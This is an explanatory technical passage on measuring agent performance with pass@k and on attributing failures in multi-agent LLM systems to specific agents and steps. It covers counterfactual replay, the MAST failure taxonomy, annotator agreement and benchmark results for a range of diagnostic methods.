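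$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \binom{n-c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the chance that $k$ runs drawn from the $n$ all failed. With two successes in ten runs, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

The ranking of two systems can change with $k$, the number of attempts allowed per task. Suppose one system always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving each of 80 tasks on any attempt and never solves the other 20. With one attempt, the first system solves 50% of the tasks and the second solves 32% on average. With ten attempts, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves more than 79% on average.

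Kim and colleagues found such a reversal on LawBench, where the system has to name the criminal charges in a case. They used Meta-Harness to improve a harness for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and compared it with the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness. The smaller model scored 44% on a single attempt, 16 percentage points more than the larger one. It fell behind at 11 attempts, and by 64 attempts it had solved 56% of the tasks to the larger model's 60%.

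Compared with its starting point, the smaller model gained 25 points on a single attempt but only 3 over 64 attempts. It solved seven tasks it had never solved before, and no longer solved four that it previously had. About 21 of the 25 points came from tasks the original harness had already solved at least once. The improvement is still useful to someone who gets one answer and can't check it, but much less useful to someone who can test many answers or who wants new successes to train a model on.

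The search did sometimes make new tasks solvable when the system could look things up. On HotpotQA, the original program often repeated the user's question as its second query. For a question about the film *Blow Out*, it never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs. The improved harness used what it learned from the first articles to search further. It found the article in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122.

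Such cases were rare among the hardest questions. With Qwen3-8B, the original harness solved 70.7% of the hard HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts, and two improved harnesses solved between 70.7% and 73.2%. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% in the original harness. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 41 hard questions, so these results differ by at most three questions, which alone proves little. But none of the 40 harnesses from one search beat the larger model on the hard questions at any number of attempts.

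The hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone apps, left more room for improvement. Over 128 attempts, the improved harnesses raised the share solved from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. Letting the same model reason for longer in the original harness also raised it to 92.1%.

Kim and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA search with more hard questions in the search set, in case the original had included too few. Accuracy on a single attempt at the hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost the same as the larger model's, but the share solved in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%.

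## What does it mean to say that one step caused a failure?

A failed run often contains several mistakes, some of them harmless. Saying that one step caused the failure means that the system would have succeeded if that step had gone differently. Most researchers in the field accept this idea, but they disagree about which step to name when changing any one of several would have prevented the failure, and about how the later steps should behave in the hypothetical run.

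### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term failure attribution, wrote their definition for Who&When, a collection of 184 labeled failures. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test step $t$ of a failed run, we replace the action there with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later ones "accordingly to ensure correctness." If we call the result $\tau^{(t)}$, the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success:

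$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

The phrase about later steps can be read in two ways. On the first reading, every later step becomes correct. Fixing the first mistake then always rescues a solvable task, so the definition picks that mistake even if it was trivial. On the second, later steps react to the correction but can still go wrong, so the definition picks the first mistake only if fixing it would have rescued the task. Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators to select the most severe mistakes, which fits the second reading better.

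*Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses a different definition for its benchmark, TraceElephant, which has 220 failed runs. The decisive step there is the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\le t}\oplus c)=1 \ \text{for every continuation } c\,\}.$$

Here $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, and $\oplus$ attaches a continuation to it. Taken literally, this definition would often pick the end of the run, because a language model could in principle detect an earlier error at any time before the answer is returned. The benchmark therefore adds a rule about roles. If a later component has the job of catching an error, the run counts as recoverable until that component misses it, and the benchmark then attributes the failure to that component.

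Suppose the encyclopedia system is asked for Madeira's population density in 2011. The retrieval step returns the population for 2001. A checker, prompted to confirm that every figure matches the question, approves the 2001 figure. A calculator correctly divides it by the archipelago's area, and a last step writes up the result.

Under the Who&When definition, the retrieval step is decisive. Correcting the checker would also have made the run succeed, because the checker would have sent the figure back, but retrieval came earlier. Under the TraceElephant definition, the checker is decisive, because the system could still have recovered until the checker approved the wrong year. The calculator is not decisive under either definition, although the wrong density first appears in its output.

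Two annotators could therefore agree on every fact about this run and still give it different labels. A diagnostic method that selected the retrieval step would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other. The labels also suggest different repairs. A team whose searches fail in many ways might benefit more from a stricter checker, while a team with one badly worded search prompt should fix the prompt.

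People assigned the labels in both benchmarks by reading traces. For Who&When, three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, often because several agents had made mistakes, and settled the doubtful cases by discussion. TraceElephant's annotators also discussed doubtful cases. Before discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

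Some disagreements come from missing information. The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In the Madeira example, the checker is at fault only if it could see which year the figure was for, and a log of outputs might not show whether it could. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that, with such logs, developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures.

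### Measuring a step's effect by replay

A finished trace can show that a mistake came before the failure, but not what would have happened without the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) therefore argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a causal claim should rest on an experiment. The experimenter restores the system to its state at the step in question, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the same agent continue.

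One successful replay proves little, because the system might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark of failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office, deal with this by also replaying the original action. If they replay each version $k$ times, and $m_1$ replays succeed with the proposed correction and $m_0$ with the original action, the estimated effect is

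$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_1}{k} - \frac{m_0}{k}.$$

The first term is the success rate with the correction, and the second is the success rate without it. The second term matters because a failed run can succeed when a step is replayed without any correction. When Canale and Soulis replayed randomly chosen steps unchanged, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had kept only runs that rarely recovered when restarted from an early point. In *MASIF* (2026), 42.1% of the failed runs of MathChat, a math system, succeeded when steps were replayed unchanged, and correcting the steps brought no clear further benefit.

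Here are some invented results for the Madeira run, with 20 replays of each kind for each step. The corrected checker rejects the figure and asks for another search. The calculator made no mistake, so its "correction" repeats the same sum.

| Step | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original step | Effect in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 70 | 48 to 92 |
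| Checker | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 65 | 43 to 87 |
| Calculator | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 5 | −11 to 21 |

If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the two success rates and $n$ is the number of replays of each kind, the standard error of the effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

The standard error for the retrieval step is $\sqrt{0.85\times0.15/20+0.15\times0.85/20}$, or 11.3 points, and the interval extends about twice that far on either side. This approximation is rough when only one or two replays succeed. The original retrieval step led to success in three of its 20 replays because the checker, which runs again in each replay, sometimes caught the error.

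The replays show that retrieval and checking both mattered a lot. They don't show which mattered more, since the difference between the two effects is 5 points, give or take 31. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 800 replays of each kind for each step. Even with unlimited replays, the choice between the earlier step and the missed check would depend on how we define the cause of a failure.

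Replays also take a lot of computation. The table required 120 replays for three steps. The runs in *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps, so testing every step this thoroughly would take 2,640 replays per failure. Canale and Soulis instead test one proposed correction at a time, with five replays of each kind. The margin of error for an effect like the retrieval step's is then about 44 points either way, so their scores are informative mainly as averages over 62 runs.

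*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a more lenient rule, under which a step is responsible if any one of $K$ corrected replays succeeds. Suppose a system recovers by itself in 20% of replays and the corrections do nothing. With five replays, the step will count as responsible 67% of the time ($1-0.8^5$). A larger $K$ makes it easier to find a repair but also means that more steps are wrongly counted as responsible.

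### Why the question is hard

A replay tests one particular correction, and a different correction at the same step may have a different effect. In one *ReplayRCA* run, an agent paid a customer's refunds for late deliveries but failed the final check because the required email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models diagnosed the run. Nine rewrote the email, and with each rewrite at least four of five replays succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Three models changed the action nine steps earlier so that the agent looked up an order. Two of them chose the same order, and three of five replays succeeded. The third chose another order, and one of five succeeded, compared with none with the original action at that step. The last model changed the amount of a refund just before the email, and none of its replays succeeded, compared with three of five with the original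 refund.

Errors can also spread or disappear. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, give the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step but shows no visible problem until it gets stuck in a loop much later. Other early errors do no lasting damage. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, a later search can often recover information that an agent failed to retrieve, but if another agent invents something to fill the gap, later agents may have trouble detecting it. An annotator who marks the incomplete search as the cause may be blaming an error that the system could easily have corrected.

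Two errors can cancel each other out. If one step wrongly multiplies a figure by a thousand and a later step wrongly divides it by a thousand, the answer comes out right, and correcting only one of the errors makes it wrong. If the run failed for some other reason, a replay that fixed only one of them might show no benefit, although both steps were faulty.

Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose a run succeeds 10% of the time as it stands, 10% with either of two steps corrected, and 90% with both corrected. Correcting either step alone has no effect, so the Who&When definition would find no decisive step. *DCFA* extends that definition by naming the step whose correction reduces failure most, but here the two steps tie. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, which averages what each correction adds over every possible order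 of corrections. In this example, the first correction adds nothing and the second adds 80 percentage points, so each step receives 40. This divides the credit fairly but requires replaying combinations of steps, whose number doubles with every step included. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the method's validation used only two synthetic models.

When an agent fails because it omitted an action, no single step contains the mistake. In 17 of the 33 *ReplayRCA* failures that involved images, the agent never opened an attachment. Telling it to open one was often a good repair, and the proposed corrections had an average effect of 50 points in these runs, compared with 28 in runs where the agent had looked at the images. But the agent usually had several chances to look, so labeling one of them as the mistake is somewhat arbitrary.

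The fault may also lie outside the run, in the system's design. The "Knowledge Retrieval Agent" that ADAS designed had no source to retrieve from. Replacing its invented facts with real ones might make any given run succeed, and a replay would then correctly show that the step had a large effect. But the next run would go wrong at the same place, because the agent would still have no search tool. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a diagnostic method that replays candidate steps checks only the next three steps instead of waiting for the final result, partly because flaws in a system's design often make the run fail later even after a sound correction.

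It can also be hard to say what the correct action would have been. Huo and colleagues point out that different answers, and different ways of reaching them, may be equally acceptable. One developer may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting with code.

Restoring the system's earlier state exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved alike, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed a problem. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it as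 well removed every difference. The differences did not change the final grades, and nobody has measured how much they matter when a language model makes the decisions. *ReplayRCA* guards against them by using an environment without randomness and checking that every observation before the chosen step exactly matches the original.

Changing the record of a run also doesn't undo what the agent did. If an agent has paid the wrong refund, editing its history to show the right amount leaves the wrong amount in the customer's account, so a replay from that point would test a situation that could never arise.

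### MAST, a list of fourteen failure modes

Another approach is to classify what went wrong without naming a decisive step. The most widely used list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) and has 14 failure modes in three categories. The percentages are shares of all the failures identified in the paper.

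| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%), repeating steps (15.7%), losing conversation history (2.8%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation (2.2%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), drifting from the task (7.4%), withholding information (0.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
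| Checking the work (23.5%) | Stopping too early (6.2%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%) |

Cemri and colleagues derived the modes from the traces, a method social scientists call grounded theory. Expert annotators read 150 traces, described the failures they saw, and grouped similar descriptions. They then labeled traces independently, compared the results, and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.79 on systems that had not been used to build the list. A language model that applied the labels agreed with the human annotators at 0.77, which was high enough for Cemri and colleagues to use it on a much larger collection of traces.

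These figures are higher than the agreement on decisive steps in TraceElephant, probably in part because annotators have an easier question to answer. In the Madeira run, an annotator can mark the checker's approval as incorrect verification without deciding whether the checker or the retrieval step caused the failure.

For the same reason, the presence of a failure mode in a run doesn't show that it caused the run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) labelled failure modes in both failed and successful runs by three models. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, so it is a useful warning sign for that model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Since half of that model's successful runs contained the mistake, it can't be enough on its own to cause failure, although it may raise the risk. According to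 Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Cemri and colleagues tested changes to whole designs, two of which improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. But Cemri and colleagues did not remove individual failures from a run to see whether it would then have succeeded.

The list also reflects the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private context. Three MAST modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) depend on a shared process and had no equivalent there. Other problems were missing from the list, such as an agent never discovering that another could do what it needed.

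### When experts mark different steps

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) objects to giving each failure a single label. It argues that a run can have several reasonable explanations, depending on what the analyst thinks the agents should have done. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, records these differences instead of settling them by discussion.

The dataset contains 289 logs from 121 system configurations. Of these logs, 169 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, and average 33 steps. The other 120 come from teams that CaptainAgent assembled automatically, and average 8 steps. To label the logs, In and colleagues recruited three annotators through a freelancing site and screened them with technical interviews and trial logs. The annotators had between 5 and more than 10 years of experience in AI. Working independently, they marked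 every step as failing or not, explained each failure, and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

Of the steps that at least one annotator marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. These percentages exclude steps that nobody marked, so they don't count agreement that a step was fine. Disagreement between pairs of annotators reached about 60%.

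The annotators also had a broader task than identifying what caused the failure. They had to judge whether each action was correct and mark every occurrence of a repeated mistake. In the Madeira run, one careful annotator might mark retrieval and the checker while another marks only retrieval, although both would name retrieval as the earliest decisive step. MP-Bench therefore shows that experts disagree about which steps are faulty, but not how often they would disagree about a single decisive step after agreeing on a definition.

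To test models, In and colleagues had each one list the faulty steps three times, then ranked the steps by how often it named them. They compared this ranking with the one from the human annotators, using a measure called normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). In its simpler version, a ranking of $K$ steps earns

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $g_i$ is the share of annotators who marked the step in position $i$. Dividing by the score of the best possible ranking gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose three, two and one annotators marked three steps, respectively. A model that lists the right three steps but swaps the first two earns 0.92. A benchmark that accepted only the top step would give it nothing.

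On the Magentic-One logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 for the first five steps in its ranking, compared with 0.24 for a random ranking. On the shorter CaptainAgent logs, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.42 for a random ranking. Combining one answer from each of three different models worked better than combining three answers from any one of them. A second model, acting as judge, rated most models' explanations as close to the experts'.

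In and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of near-random performance at naming the decisive step came from the single-label benchmarks rather than from a lack of ability in the models. Their criticism of the benchmarks is persuasive, because a benchmark with one accepted answer will reject some sensible diagnoses, as the Madeira example shows. But In and colleagues changed the logs, the question and the scoring together, and did not grade the same answers both ways. A measure that gives 0.92 for the wrong top step will produce higher numbers even if the models are no better at finding the decisive one. The score of 0.58 on the longer logs is also low enough that the models could still be making many real mistakes.

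There is also a good practical case for a single label, since a developer needs a place to start and a list of eight questionable steps may be little help. The ranking in MP-Bench is a compromise that lets the developer begin with the steps all three experts marked. Results from *ReplayRCA* suggest that agreement is a reasonable guide. When a model chose the step that most other models chose, its correction raised the success rate by 48 points on average, compared with 31 points when it chose a different step. The two averages come from different mixes of runs, so the comparison is loose. The popular choice was the better first guess, but many of the less popular choices would also have repaired the run, and a benchmark with one label would have marked them wrong.

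## How accurately can software name the responsible agent and step?

The experts who labeled Who&When's 184 failed runs needed nearly half an hour for each. A team that tests new designs every day can't spend that long on each failure, so researchers have tried using language models instead.

Zhang and colleagues collected the runs from 127 systems. The hand-built Magentic-One team produced 58 of the failures. The other 126 systems are teams that CaptainAgent assembled for one question each, and they contributed one failure each. The questions come from GAIA and a similar benchmark, AssistantBench. A diagnostic method gets the question and the log, and has to name one agent and one step. *Agent accuracy* is the share of runs in which it names the labeled agent, and *step accuracy* is the share in which it names the labeled step.

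Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of putting a log to a language model:

- **Whole log.** The model reads everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model sees the log one step at a time and judges whether the latest step contains a mistake. The procedure ends at the first "yes."
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

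Small error rates compound in the last two procedures. If the model wrongly flags one sound step in ten, a step-by-step reading gets past nine sound steps only 39% of the time. A binary search through 16 steps needs four correct answers in a row, so a model that answers correctly 80% of the time finds the right step in only 41% of runs.

The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the responsible step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two of the strongest reasoning models of the time, were also not accurate enough to be useful.

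Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps, and a method that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests a simple rule that looks for error messages, retries, repetition and drift from the task. On the Magentic-One runs, the rule named the right agent 65.5% of the time but the right step only 17.2%. GPT-4o, given the same logs, scored 50.0% for agents and 17.2% for steps. High agent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified what went wrong.

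### Newer models

Plain prompting works much better with recent models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five of them on Who&When. All their percentages are whole fractions of 63 and 28, so the test split appears to contain only 91 of the 184 runs. These are the combined results:

| Model | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
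|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 46% |

With 91 runs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the table can't show which model is best. But all five models have at least 2.7 times the step accuracy of the best method in the original experiments. Some of the increase could come from models memorizing the labels, which have been public since 2025. The study doesn't check whether the models saw them in training.

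Zheng and colleagues conclude that making models larger is not enough, because accuracy does not rise steadily with size. That is true of the seven small open models they tested (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), which named the right step in 8% to 18% of runs, but it doesn't fit the gap between those models and the five in the table. Still, improvement has been uneven. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a step accuracy on all 184 runs of 16% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025.

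### What an output-only log leaves out

The Who&When logs leave out some of what each agent was given to read, so a reader can't always tell from them what needs repair. Suppose a log shows that the encyclopedia system found the article on the parish and then wrote a summary that doesn't mention Madeira. The summarizer may have received the whole article and dropped the key fact, or the code may have cut the article off after 500 words, possibly before that fact appeared. The log looks the same in both cases, but the first calls for a new prompt and the second for a change to the code.

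TraceElephant, the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, fills these gaps. Its software copies every request and reply between a running system and its language model. It recorded 380 runs, of which 220 failed. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Each record includes the prompts, the history the model could see, the tool results, and the system's settings and code. The benchmark also provides a working copy of each system for rerunning it.

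The researchers removed parts of this information to measure how much it helps. The diagnosing model, GPT-4o, had the correct answer to the task and could look through every step's output and open the full input of any step.

| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's description and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the input to each step | 56% | 19% |
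| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports that full records improved step accuracy by 76%, a relative increase that amounts to 13 percentage points. This is still a large gain for a change that requires only better record-keeping. Removing the correct answer lowered step accuracy from 30.3% to 26.1%.

Giving the model the whole record at once produced a step accuracy of 28.1%, and letting it open inputs as needed worked only slightly better. Reading step by step scored 16.7%, although it had been the best method on Who&When, and binary search scored 12.9%. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that the longer records in TraceElephant overload the model as the text accumulates.

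A method is unlikely to reach 100% on these labels, because the annotators did not always agree on the step at first, even with full records and a shared definition.

### Training a model on labeled failures

Training on failures with known causes might make a language model better at diagnosis, but experts label failures too slowly to produce large numbers of examples. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automatically generated more than 2,000 labeled failures using runs from six multi-agent systems.

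The researchers got the labels in two ways. For a run that failed, a language model with access to the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the software reruns the system from there. If the run still fails, the software restores that step and tries the next one. The earliest step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. For a run that succeeded, the software corrupts a randomly chosen step and reruns the rest. If the run then fails, the corrupted step is the label. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these examples with GRPO, rewarding it for naming the right agent and step.

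The resulting model, AgenTracer-8B, correctly names the responsible agent 63.6% of the time and the step 32.1% of the time on Who&When, without seeing the tasks' correct answers. It reportedly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, by up to 18 points. The frontier models of 2026 seem to do better with plain prompting, but a small specialized model costs far less to run.

Some of the training labels are probably wrong, because the published procedure reruns the system only once after each correction, and a rerun may succeed by chance. If the real mistake comes after step 10 and any rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, the procedure will label one of the first ten steps as the mistake 65% of the time.

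Runs with deliberately inserted errors have reliable labels, but those errors may be unusually easy to recognize. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a very simple method that describes each step by the words and short strings of characters in it, and learns from pairs of steps in the same run which one is more likely to be at fault. The method found the exact step 91% of the time on Who&When Pro, a collection of 6,257 failures with inserted errors, but only 27% of the time on the natural failures in TraceElephant. The accuracy of two neural networks trained for comparison also fell steeply, from over 70% to 19% and 11%.

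The 91% can't reflect much understanding of the failures. When Duan and colleagues hid the task and masked the content words in each step, the method still found 87% of the inserted errors. Inserting an error apparently leaves traces in the wording or format that have little to do with the mistake. These traces also differ between systems. On failures from a system it had not seen in training, the method was right 49.0% of the time overall, slightly less often than always naming the last step (49.4%).

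AgenTracer-8B did perform well on natural failures. If a method has been tested only on inserted errors, a high score is weak evidence of how it will perform on natural failures.

### Following an error through the run

Models that diagnose failures often choose a step that only passed an error along. In the earlier example about Madeira's population density, a careless reader might blame the calculator, which worked correctly but was given the wrong year's figure.

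Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to prevent this by first working out how information moved through the run. Their method, EMFA, has five stages, most of which use a language model:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible, usually the final answer.
2. It draws a graph with an arrow from each step that produced a piece of information to each step that used it.
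3. It follows the arrows back from the final answer, then goes forward again and notes where an error entered, spread, changed or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without getting anywhere.
4. It picks up to two suspects from the graph and up to two from the loops.
5. It judges whether fixing each suspect would have rescued the run, and chooses one.

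In the Madeira run, tracing the answer back leads through the calculator and the checker to the retrieval step. The calculator should turn out to have only passed the error on, leaving retrieval and the checker as possible causes of the failure.

With GPT-4o, EMFA named the right agent 69% of the time and the right step 45% of the time across all of Who&When. GPT-4o named the right step only 12.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. EMFA's step accuracy fell to 26% when GPT-4o chose the suspects directly, without the graph or the loops. Removing only the loops lowered it to 33%, and removing only the graph lowered it to 10%.

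But EMFA did worse with newer models, with step accuracies of about 35% or 36% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. The method includes rules for dividing responsibility, for example between an agent that wrote a bad plan and one that carried it out. These rules and the prompts may suit GPT-4o especially well, or they may mainly help it match the habits of the people who labeled Who&When. A language model also makes the judgment in EMFA's final stage, so nothing confirms that the proposed fix would have worked.

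An earlier method of this type, CHIEF, builds a layered graph and works down from large parts of the task to single steps. On the whole benchmark, it identifies the responsible agent correctly in 70% of cases and the step in 40%. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which introduced CHIEF, warns that an invented connection in the graph can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and that the method may not work when several small mistakes add up, because it looks for one decisive mistake.

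Another option is to remove most of the log before the model reads it. DuoTrace, the method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct the steps of successful runs. Steps that the network reconstructs badly are unusual. DuoTrace gives the diagnosing model only the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run, along with their immediate neighbors in the chain of calls.

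The filter raised step accuracy for all six methods Zhang and colleagues tried it with, by 7.7 points on average, even though an unusual step isn't necessarily wrong. GPT-5 improved from 16% to 30%. The best combination used CORRECT, a method that consults a store of known errors, with the model Qwen3.5-plus. Its step accuracy rose from 42% to 50%, and its agent accuracy from 62.5% to 72%.

### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the system

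Unlike the methods above, which stop at a diagnosis, *DoVer* (2025) tests its diagnosis. It divides the log into separate attempts at the task, suggests what went wrong in an attempt, edits the run accordingly and lets the system continue. If the edit doesn't help, the diagnosis was probably wrong or incomplete.

This requires saving a system's state and restarting from it. Adding this to two existing systems took considerable engineering work, and *DoVer* notes that systems whose agents work in parallel, or whose controls are hidden, would need more. Its tests covered web research and math problems. A language model also judged part of the outcome, such as whether the system had carried out the edit, so the evidence comes partly from that model's judgment and not only from the reruns.

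TraceElephant measures how much replay improves accuracy. GPT-4o first proposed up to three suspected steps and described what each should have produced. The software then reran the system with a changed request at the suspected step and checked whether the next few steps improved. Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. Without the correct answers, it raised step accuracy by only 1.5 points.

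These gains are small for the effort involved, but scoring replay by its agreement with a single label can understate its usefulness, because fixing a different step may also make the run succeed.

FAMAS repeats the whole failed task several times and looks for actions that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, this method had a step accuracy of 29% on Who&When without any judgment by a language model. It needs the correct answer to tell the successful runs from the failed ones.

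### Reading the model's activations

A model may contain useful information that it doesn't express in its answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for such information in the *activations* of small open models, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Each step of a log produces a long list of these numbers, $x$. A *probe* is a simple formula that turns the list into a score for how likely the step is to be the labeled one:

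$$s(x) = w^{\top}\hat{x} + b.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rescaled list. Training on labeled runs sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but leaves the language model unchanged. The probe scores every step in a new run and selects the one with the highest score.

Using the probe means ignoring the model's own answer. The researchers also tried to improve that answer with a method they call *grafting*. They first searched for attention heads that tended to focus on the labeled step. (Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information from one place in the text to another.) They then searched for heads with a strong influence on which step number the model wrote. For a new run, up to five heads of the first kind vote on a step, and the software adjusts the activations of the second kind to favor that step's number. These are the step accuracies over the same 91 runs, in percent:

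| Model | Best of three prompting methods | Grafting | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 35 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15 | 31 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 24 | 42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 31 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 | 32 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11 | 23 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 21 | 37 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states contain information about which step failed that their answers leave out. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter model came close to frontier models. But the probes were trained on labeled runs and the prompted models were not, so the comparison also reflects the benefit of seeing examples. A probe can learn patterns in the labels, such as where in a run the labeled step tends to be, without using any information about the failure itself. Position can't explain the whole result, because always naming the same step number is right for at most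 about 22% of the Who&When runs. Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate probe at two places in every layer of each network, and they don't explain how they chose which one to report. If they chose by test score, luck could account for several points.

Another signal comes from comparing two versions of the same model. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use a model that has been through reinforcement learning and the version from before that training. They score an action $a$ in situation $s$ by

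$$A(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the later and earlier versions give the action, and $\beta$ is a constant. If training made the action more likely, the score is positive. Under the paper's assumptions, this equals the action's advantage over the trained model's average choice. Oh and colleagues report that it comes close to the step accuracy of a specially trained method on Who&When, without using any labeled failures. It requires access to both versions, which companies rarely provide for their best models.

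### Rules that ignore the content

A method can score well without reading the run if the labeled step is usually in the same place. To study this problem, Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench from the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In a *silent failure*, the agent doesn't complete the task, but nothing crashes and the conversation ends politely.

τ-bench judges success by the final state of a database, so the researchers could check exactly when a run became impossible to rescue. After each step, they tested whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the right state. If a wrong refund or booking made that impossible, they called it the decisive step. If the task was still achievable at the end, the agent had simply stopped too early. Such a run has no decisive step in this sense, so the label goes by convention to the point where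 the agent gave up.

Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. The other 530 failures were cases of stopping too early.

On three sets of runs where early stopping was common, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o and an activation-based method both scored lower on all three sets. The rule does well because agents usually give up at the end and because the runs are short. In one set of 34 failures, 14 had only one step.

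The diagnosing models often used different criteria from the labels to pick the responsible step. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause, such as a misunderstanding of the request, while the label marked the step where the agent gave up. When the researchers explained the labeling convention to Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another, but it was still less accurate than always naming the last step.

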